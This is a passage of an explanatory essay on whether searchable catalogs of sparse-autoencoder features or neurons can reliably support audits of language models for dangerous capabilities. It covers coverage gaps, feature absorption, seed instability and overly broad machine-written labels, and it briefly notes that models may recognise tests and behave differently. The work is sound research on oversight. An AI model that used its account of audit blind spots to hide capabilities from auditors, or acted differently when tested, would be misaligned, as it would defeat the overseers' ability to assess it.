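# Can a searchable catalog of model features support reliable audits for dangerous capabilities?

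## What a feature catalog is and what an audit asks of it

A feature catalog is a searchable collection of short descriptions of a language model's features, with one entry per feature. A feature is a unit of the model's internal activity that tends to respond to a recognizable property of the text, such as mentions of a particular bridge or code with a security hole. Researchers use catalogs to study how models work. An auditor could also use one to look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm, such as giving effective help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. The auditor would search for a phrase like "making a virus more contagious", read the matching descriptions, and investigate anything alarming.

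Searching a feature catalog is attractive because the usual approach, giving the model tasks and grading its answers, can miss harmful capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, because they may not have found the right prompt, or the model may have recognized the test and behaved differently. The agenda calls for ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities that are hard to draw out in a lab, and searching the model's internals looks like a candidate.

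### How activations become features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations, with roughly one number per neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a catalog with one entry per neuron would often group unrelated things together. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model encodes far more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this hypothesis as still unproven. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of neurons, and the activations at any one token are roughly the sum of a few such directions at different strengths.

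A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes the activations $x$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

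Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on at some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $c$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many tokens:

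$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. With that term alone, the SAE could activate thousands of features for every token, and none of them would have to mean anything. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the strength of each active feature and is weighted by $\lambda$. It uses strengths rather than a count of active features because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the training procedure can't use it to tell how to adjust the SAE. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the SAE could halve the penalty and keep the same output by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features at each token.

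An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is good for so few active features, but it leaves up to 35% of the variance uncaptured. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so it is effectively smaller than its feature count suggests.

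*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team shifted over the previous year from fully decomposing models into parts toward safety work with nearer-term benefits. Other groups still produce feature dictionaries, and several models released in 2026 have one.

### From a dictionary to a catalog

Training produces numbered directions without names. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest Claude dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, but someone had to read the texts that activate it to find that out. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a language model usually does the labeling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran ten million tokens of text through the models under study and recorded where each feature fired. They then showed another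 model 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long with the firing tokens marked, and asked it for a short description to serve as the feature's label. They put the cost at about $200 per million features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call such a description a hypothesis, which seems right because the labeling model has guessed what a few dozen excerpts have in common.

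The best-known public catalog is Neuronpedia, a site created by Johnny Lin, whose search function covers 50 million items. One of its entries is feature 5946 in a dictionary of 16,384 features, trained on the tenth layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o mini labeled the feature "terms and phrases related to searching and search queries". The entry lists the output tokens that the feature promotes most strongly, nearly all of them forms of the word "search", and shows that the feature is active on 0.097% of tokens. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that an entry can also include the texts that activate the feature most. Users can vote on the label, write a competing one, or paste in their own text to see whether it activates the feature.

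Users can search in two main ways. They can type a query, and the site ranks labels by how close they are to it in meaning. Or they can supply a passage, and the site runs it through the model and lists the features that fired. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, added a variant of the second method that shows the top features for each token, though only for one dictionary at a time. Searching with a passage avoids the labels, but it can return features that respond to a single word rather than to what the user is looking for. In an example from Neuronpedia's documentation, a user searches a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations* for features that respond to the title, and the first result is a feature that fires on the word "Great".

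Neuronpedia lists only models whose weights anyone can download, so an audit of a closed model needs the developer's own catalog or enough access to build one. A catalog also ordinarily has to be built and labeled again for each model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) tries to avoid this with a library of 65,536 features, trained jointly on four models and labeled once. For each feature, the library stores example texts, a machine-written description, and a measure of how strongly each model uses it. A new model then needs only one linear map from the library's features to its own activations. This saves only part of the work, because the map left 59% and 73% of the variance unexplained for the two held-out models, Mistral and Qwen, and whatever Wu and Che found in that remainder needed new labels.

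### Recall, precision and the cost of a miss

Reading through a dictionary of 34 million features at one minute per entry would take about 64 years without a break, so the auditor reads only the labels that a search returns. Lawyers and doctors face the same problem when they search large collections of documents: there are too many items to read, a short description stands in for each, and the person who wrote the description did not know what later searchers would ask. Research on document retrieval is therefore a fair guide, and its two basic measures apply directly to feature catalogs.

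Suppose a catalog contains 10 features relevant to hazardous capabilities. A search returns 20 features, including 6 of those 10. Precision is the share of returned features that are relevant, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. Recall is the share of relevant features that the search returned, here 6 out of 10, or 60%.

If each of the 14 false alarms takes half an hour to dismiss, the auditor loses a working day. But if one of the 4 misses was the only sign that the model could help someone build a weapon, the audit has cleared a dangerous model. Misses are also harder to notice. An auditor can work out precision by checking the search results, but recall depends on the total number of relevant features, which is 10 in this example and unknown in a real audit.

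Recall can't be the only goal, because a search that returns the entire catalog has perfect recall but still leaves the auditor with 64 years of work. How much recall an audit needs depends on what the auditor does with the result. If the search only suggests leads for ordinary testing, 60% recall is fine, because it still gives the auditor 6 good leads they didn't have before. Low recall becomes dangerous when someone treats an empty result as evidence of safety.

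### Topic, capability and propensity

It isn't clear which features are "relevant", although the discussion so far has assumed it is. A label like "biological weapons" can mean three different things.

A *topic* is what a text is about. A feature that fires on discussions of biological weapons may also fire on a news report about a disarmament treaty. A *capability* is what the model can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines it roughly as what the model would usually succeed at if it tried, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a nearly identical definition from the philosophical literature. A *propensity* is what the model tends to do. A model that knows how to talk someone through making a bioweapon but refuses every time has the capability without the propensity. *PropensityBench*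 (2025), which tests whether models under pressure will use dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely independent of the tendency to misuse them.

An audit for dangerous capabilities must establish what a model can do, while feature labels mostly describe what a feature responds to. For example, feature 5946 fires on text about searching, but its entry contains nothing on whether Gemma 2 9B is good at searching. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and for dangerous content, including the production of bioweapons, but warned against inferring much from their existence. They point out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young go further and hold that practically all useful safety assessments today are behavioral, because model internals are not yet understood well enough for rigorous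 evaluation. On that view, a matching label is at most a reason to run a behavioral test.

### Four links

For a search to turn up a hazardous capability that the model really has, four things need to go right:

1. The hazard has a feature in the catalog ($F$).
2. The label on that feature names the hazard ($L$).
3. The auditor's query matches the label ($Q$).
4. The auditor recognizes the match for what it is and confirms the capability ($C$).

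The probability of success is then a product, in which each factor is conditional on the links before it:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(F) \times P(L \mid F) \times P(Q \mid F, L) \times P(C \mid F, L, Q)$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each factor is 0.8. Out of 100 hazards, 80 have a feature, 64 also have a fitting label, about 51 come up in the search, and about 41 make it through the final stage, since $0.8^4 = 0.4096$. The audit therefore misses more than half of the hazards. Perfecting any one stage would raise the share found to only about 51%. To find 90% of the hazards with four equally reliable stages, each stage would have to work about 97.4% of the time.

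Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular hazardous capability. The auditor then runs a search that finds the capability 41% of the time if it is there, and never confirms one that isn't. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability is still about 6%. With a success rate of 95%, it would have dropped to about half a percent.

The product doesn't assume that the links are independent, but real estimates have to match the conditions in each term. A study might find that 80% of labels are accurate on a random sample of features. That figure isn't $P(L \mid F)$, which concerns features for rare hazards, and a labeler may do worse on those. A hazard can have several features, and an auditor can try several queries, which improves the chance of success. If two routes were fully independent and each had a 0.41 chance of success, at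 least one would succeed about 65% of the time. Real routes share a labeler, a dictionary and an auditor's vocabulary, so they will tend to fail together and the gain will be smaller.

The first factor, $P(F)$, is the catalog's coverage, and here the comparison with documents begins to fit less well. Recall in the ten-feature example counted only features in the catalog, so even a search with perfect recall would miss a hazard that has no feature. A library has gaps too, but a document exists whether or not anybody indexes it. If the first indexer describes it poorly, a second can describe it better.

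The features in a catalog depend partly on how the dictionary was trained. The number of features, the sparsity penalty, the training text and the random starting point all affect which features get an entry. Paulo and colleagues compared two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on the same ten million tokens. About 30% of the features in the 131,000-feature dictionary fired 200 times or fewer, compared with about 10% in the 16,000-feature one. They infer that the larger dictionary had picked up more features peculiar to its training data. Two teams can therefore catalog the same model and end up with different entries, and relabeling won't help with a hazard that neither dictionary isolated. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that a search for a feature may fail because of the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data or the encoder. They add that even when a feature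 exists but doesn't fire, other features in the model may still carry the information.

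## Whether a hazardous capability has an entry in the catalog

Even a very large catalog can have big gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. If hazardous capabilities were covered at the same rate, a catalog built on that dictionary would have no entry for about 40% of them, and no search of the catalog could find those.

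To check for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each. A human rater then judged whether any label named the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing its feature responds to. A label about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman was too broad to count. Since the rater judged labels, a borough with a good feature but a vague label counted as missing. The 60% therefore combines the first two links of the search, $P(F)$ and $P(L \mid F)$, so the share of boroughs with a feature may be somewhat higher.

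### Rare concepts need very large dictionaries

Whether a concept gets a feature depends heavily on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely or not at all lacked one. The other categories followed the same pattern, with a similar frequency threshold.

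The threshold depends on the number of live features, meaning those that fire at all on a large sample of text. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

| Features in the dictionary | Share that are live | Live features | Frequency that gives a concept an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
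| 1 million | 98% | about 1 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 65% | about 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 35% | about 12 million | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

If text about a particular dangerous technique appears once in a billion tokens, this rule implies that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have roughly even odds of including one for that technique. That is about 80 times as many as the largest Claude dictionary has. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn a feature for it, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise by a factor of about 80 × 80, or more than 6,000. Labeling would be cheap by comparison, at about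 $200,000 for a billion features, based on the $200 per million that Paulo and colleagues reported.

This extrapolates a long way from an experiment on names like "beryllium" and "mango". Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express, because a text search can count those. A dangerous technique may have no name, and people can describe it in hundreds of ways, so it's hard even to say how common it is. Still, a catalog seems more likely to miss specific know-how than broad topics. Broad topics such as bioweapons are common enough to have features in the existing dictionaries. The specific know-how that would worry an auditor most is much rarer, and rarer still if a developer removes hazardous material from the text used to train the dictionary.

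### Splitting and absorption

Making a dictionary larger also changes its existing entries. One San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. This is called feature splitting. With more features available, the SAE can learn a separate direction for each kind of text about San Francisco, which fits that text better than a single general direction would. The larger dictionaries also add concepts that the smaller one lacks. Near the San Francisco features, for example, Templeton and colleagues found a group about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

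Feature splitting can break a vague entry like "computer security" into entries narrow enough to identify a hazard. But no single entry then covers the whole topic, so an auditor who finds one of eleven relevant features may think it is the only one.

In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature remains in the catalog but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) illustrate this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* with a "math" feature and an "algebra" feature, drawing on earlier work by David Chanin and colleagues. The sparsity penalty causes absorption, as a small calculation shows.

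Suppose the model represents "math" as a direction $m$ and the part that is special to algebra as a direction $a$. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. On a text about algebra, the activations are $m + a$. The SAE can rebuild them in two ways:

1. It activates a "math" feature with direction $m$ and an "algebra" feature with direction $a$, each at strength 1. The penalty is $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$.
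2. It activates only an "algebra" feature, whose direction is $m + a$. That direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favors the second, which has a lower sparsity penalty. The second requires the "math" feature to stay off on algebra, since otherwise the SAE would add $m$ twice. The dictionary therefore ends up with a "math" feature that fires on geometry and calculus but not on algebra. SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest features also favor the second solution, because it uses one of the $k$ places instead of two.

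Suppose a catalog has a feature for exploiting software vulnerabilities. It fires on attacks against browsers, phones and web servers, and its label describes it accurately. For attacks on one make of factory controller, a narrower feature fires instead, and its label mentions only factory controllers. An auditor searches for "software exploits", finds the general feature, and checks whether it fires on any of the model's transcripts. It doesn't fire on the one transcript in which the model attacks a factory. Reading more of the general feature's examples wouldn't reveal the gap, because they include only texts on which it fires.

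### How reliably a feature fires on similar text

Absorption is one cause of what Tian and colleagues call poor sensitivity. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it fires on texts like the ones that already activate it. To measure this, they searched two million tokens for 15 short excerpts that activate a given feature. They then had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts similar to these excerpts and counted how many activated the feature. They left the feature's label out of the prompt because a bad label could have led GPT-4.1-mini to write the wrong kind of text. In early trials, adding labels made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

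Tian and colleagues tested 1,347 features from a dictionary of one million for Google's Gemma 2 2B, all of which had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability. All but 82 fired on more than half of the new texts meant to resemble their real examples, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain the failures. Human judges who did not know where each text came from reviewed 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for actual examples.

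About 6% of the features that looked good missed at least half of the cases they seemed to cover, and an auditor cannot identify those features from their labels.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for dictionaries of one million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues saw the same decline in all seven types of SAE they tested, including one designed to avoid the problems of scale. But a larger dictionary is also the obvious way to get an entry for a rare hazard. It still looks worth using, since a feature that fires on 86% of the relevant texts is far better than no feature. An auditor can partly make up for random misses by testing more texts, but if absorption causes the misses, they all fall on the same kind of text, and testing more of that kind won't help.

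The experiment provides little direct evidence about rare features. It included only features with at least 15 examples in two million tokens, which means a feature had to fire at least once in about every 133,000 tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 7,500 times rarer than that. The 15-example rule and a second filter, which kept only features that still fire on shortened excerpts, together excluded 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries.

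### Whether a second dictionary would have the same entries

The features in a catalog can depend heavily on the seed, the random starting point of training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that large dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Whether a hazard appears in a catalog could therefore depend partly on chance.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested which features reappear when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, a small and old model. They used the same text in the same order for all 96 and varied only the starting values. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On average, a feature had a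 match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in 5% or fewer.

That is much better than 30%, but the two numbers don't really conflict because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritize consistency, likewise reports a consistency score of about 0.80 out of 1 for one common type of SAE on a large language model. It also finds that consistency depends on how often a feature fires.

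The unstable features in GPT-2 tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their machine-written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features made the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions only slightly worse, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features to make the comparison fair. This is some reason to hope that a hazardous capability's feature would be stable if the capability has a large effect on what the model writes.

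There is less reason to expect features for rare hazards to reappear. Unstable features fired less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%. Even 0.18% is about one token in 550, which is far more often than a dangerous technique would come up. Nobody has shown that a feature for something a million times rarer would reappear.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then leveled off at around 8%. The older type of SAE described in the previous section, trained with a penalty on feature strengths, had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed activations less accurately at similar sparsity.

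Unstable features rarely reappear individually when the seed changes, but together they span much the same space of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. When 20 of the true features shared a two-dimensional plane, training runs with different seeds recovered the plane but divided it into different features, and a learned feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Features outside the plane reappeared nearly every time. This shows that true features sharing a plane can produce unstable learned features, but it doesn't prove that this explains every unstable feature in real models.

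A catalog can't easily show any of this, because each entry describes a single direction. Two teams could both capture the region of activation space that a hazard uses, but only one might have an entry that an auditor would recognize.

The features also have to reflect something the model has learned, and a good label doesn't guarantee that. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, some labels still had high detection scores, meaning they predicted well where their features fire. However, far fewer features reappeared across seeds than with a trained GPT-2.

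### Pooled and specialist dictionaries

Dictionaries trained with different seeds contain different features, so one remedy is to train several and combine them. How much this helps depends on the feature. If a hazard's feature appears in 75% of dictionaries, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of two dictionaries will contain it. If it appears in only 5%, an auditor would need 45 dictionaries for a 90% chance.

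Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones most likely to reappear. After a little more training, the resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much of the variance. This method works well for studying how a model works, but it may discard features that an audit needs, since the ones least likely to reappear also tend to be rare. An auditor would do better to keep every feature and accept a longer catalog.

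Another option is to train a dictionary on text from one specialist field, as Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues have proposed for rare concepts. A technique that appears once in a billion tokens of general text might appear once in a million tokens of virology papers. If the frequency rule also holds for specialist text, a dictionary trained on those papers would need about a million live features to have an even chance of including the technique, while a general dictionary would need about a billion.

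It is uncertain whether the rule holds there. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Claude's own training data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in Claude's is what matters. If it is the SAE's data, training on specialist text is an easy fix. If a concept has to be common in the model's own training data before the model represents it with a clear direction, no choice of text for the SAE will produce that direction. An auditor also has to know which field to choose and have enough text on the hazard to train on. Specialist dictionaries can therefore cover only hazards that someone has already thought of.

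### Cataloging neurons instead

All of these problems arise because researchers train the dictionary. An auditor could avoid them by cataloging the model's own neurons, which are the units inside the MLP block in each layer. Each neuron computes a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the model's running activations. The number of neurons and what they do are already set in the model, so two teams will always have the same list, and no random seed affects it.

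Researchers moved away from neurons because so many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but several results from 2026 have reopened the question of whether to use them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, which removes one of the main reasons for training a dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on the threshold for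 weak activations and on what counts as one function.

The technical companion to that essay is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Goodfire published in November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, or "experts". To test how many neurons matter at a time, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others.

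For a catalog, the most relevant results are about descriptions. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short account of what it does, and Tigges and colleagues tested those accounts in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model that saw only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** They switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones that the judge had guessed token by token from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
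- **Writing new text.** From the description, a model wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

These are strong results, and the third is especially useful for rare hazards, because an auditor could test a neuron on a topic that rarely appears in ordinary text. The detection test is easier to pass than it sounds, because most random text is about unrelated topics. A description can therefore pass without distinguishing a dangerous topic from a similar but harmless one. The descriptions are also most precise for a neuron's strongest activations. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues examined responds to Colorado and has a rare second role involving tornadoes. If a neuron has an ordinary main role and a rare hazardous one, its label may well leave out the hazard.

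The sparsity result also looks less striking in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire test also left untouched one expert that is active on every token. When that expert is counted, the Goodfire rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%.

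For searching labels, the total number of neurons matters more than how many are active at once, and the total is manageable. Based on the Gemma figures, the largest model has about 1.3 million neurons, far fewer than the 34 million features in the largest Claude dictionary. But with fewer neurons, each one may cover a broader concept. When Cammarata trained image models of different sizes, neurons in the smaller models covered coarser concepts. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger models had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave the same way, a rare hazard will probably share a neuron with a much broader topic, and the label will name that topic rather than the hazard.

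### Capabilities spread over many units

Even a complete list of well-described neurons may have no entry for a given capability. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of a fellowship program at Anthropic, examined three standard objections to interpreting models through their neurons: that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found little support for the first two objections. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

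The third objection still partly holds. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher who starts from the fact can still see how the model recalls it. An auditor searching a catalog has the much harder task of working from labels to a capability that may not be there.

A neuron can contribute to hacking knowledge without having a description that an auditor would find. In one example, a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the model completes a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and it does the same for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description doesn't mention John. An accurate description would be "the name John", but no auditor looking for cyberattack skills would search for that.

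SAE features can combine in the same way. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary without a feature for New York City could still identify it with two others, one for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State. Breaking into a company's network is far more complicated, and might draw on features for reading documentation, writing scripts, noticing error messages and keeping track of a plan, all of which a model also uses for ordinary programming. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found neurons that help detect harmful text, but a model can recognize an attack without being able to carry one out. If the ability to carry it out lies in how ordinary units work together, a search for the attack will return nothing even if every unit has an accurate entry in the catalog.

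## How machine-written labels are produced and scored

Even when a hazardous capability has a feature, an auditor who searches by words will find that feature only if its label names the hazard. Language models usually write and grade the labels. Average grades are often high, but a label can get a good grade and still be too vague to turn up in a search.

### From example texts to a label

EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues used, published an early version of it, with code, in July 2024. Both versions mark the tokens on which a feature fires in a set of excerpts, then prompt a language model to describe what the excerpts have in common. In one set, the marks enclose "over the moon" and "than meets the eye", so the label might be "common idioms".

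EleutherAI also asked the labeler to reason step by step, and showed it how strongly the feature fired on each token and which output tokens the feature promotes. None of these changes improved the scores much, and the labels often became vaguer because the labeler drew on irrelevant details.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used a recent version of this method in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, which aimed to make detectors of AI-written text that a person could inspect. For each feature, they took 10 documents, ranging from ones where it fired strongly to ones where it didn't fire. They cut each document to a short passage around the token where the feature fired most strongly, and marked every token above 10% of the feature's highest activation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then wrote a label of at most 20 words.

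### Three ways to score a label

A good label should let a reader predict where the feature fires. The three common scoring methods all test this by giving a judge, usually another language model, the label and some further text.

In *detection* scoring, the judge reads whole excerpts and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 50 excerpts that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. Suppose a feature fires on instructions for breaking into industrial control systems, and its label is "computer security". The judge says yes to 47 of the 50 firing excerpts and to 1 of the 50 silent ones, an article about passwords. The detection score is the balanced accuracy, which averages the share of firing excerpts that the judge accepts and the share of silent excerpts that it rejects:

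$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{47}{50} + \frac{49}{50}\right) = 0.96$$

An auditor who searches for "attacks on power plants" may never see this feature, even though its label scored 0.96, far above the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing.

In *fuzzing*, the judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the label. For each feature, EleutherAI used 70 excerpts that activate it, marking the activating tokens in 50 and random wrong tokens in the other 20. Fuzzing is meant to catch labels that identify the right topic but the wrong tokens. In EleutherAI's tests it mostly didn't, because the judge failed to recognize the wrongly marked excerpts.

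In *simulation* scoring, the judge guesses how strongly the feature fires on every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses $\hat{a}_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{\hat{a}}$ are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to it. Simulation is the most demanding test of a label, but EleutherAI estimated that it costs nearly 40 times as much as detection or fuzzing. The average of the two cheaper scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so they are a fair substitute at best. Dugan and colleagues used a compromise in which the judge sorts 50 documents into bands by how strongly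 the feature fires.

### Why labels come out too broad

The label "computer security" fits nearly every text that activates the example feature, but it also fits many texts that don't, so it has high recall and low precision. Suppose 100 texts in a million activate the feature. At the judge's rates above, the label fits 94 of those 100 and about 20,000 of the others, so fewer than 1 in 200 of the texts that fit the label activate the feature.

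The pipeline makes this mistake likely. The labeler is given excerpts on which the feature fires but few or no similar ones on which it stays silent, so it can't tell where the feature stops firing. If the strongest excerpts are all about cyberattacks on factories, "attacks on factories" and "computer security" both fit. As with the neuron descriptions, random silent excerpts rarely show that the broader description is wrong. If the 50 silent excerpts were about antivirus software and data breaches, the judge might mark 45 of them as matches, and the score would drop from 0.96 to 0.52.

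Labels can also be too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't", though "the word stop" would be too broad. When EleutherAI showed the labeler only the excerpts where a feature fired most strongly, the labels missed many of the weaker firings. Excerpts drawn evenly from all strengths gave better scores. A label based on the strongest excerpts can be too narrow and too broad at once. For example, "computer security in factories" could miss a feature's weaker firings on power plants and yet fit thousands of harmless texts about factory passwords.

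Dugan and colleagues informally estimated how common broad labels are. They asked language models to turn some of their labels into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns for text, and compared the matches with the places where the features fired. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Many features in this work fire on particular words or punctuation marks, such as the word "thorough" in peer reviews, which a search pattern can capture exactly. Hazard labels may well do worse, because no simple pattern captures "advice on avoiding detection while buying chemicals".

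Even so, labels of this quality can be useful. Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove only the property named in a label, then checked whether the detector's output changed as the feature's importance predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.69 and 0.81 for peer reviews, and between 0.36 and 0.62 for more varied text. Keeping only features with high label scores usually improved the correlation.

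One remedy for broad labels is to test them on near misses. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that closely resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves, and report that these are more effective at refuting wrong labels. For the control-system feature, a near miss might be a sentence about installing updates on the same controller. The label "computer security" fits that sentence too, so the labeler would need a narrower one. EleutherAI had tried taking counterexamples from features with similar directions, but similar features can fire on the same text, so a supposed counterexample may also activate the feature being labeled.

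### Shortcuts in the test data

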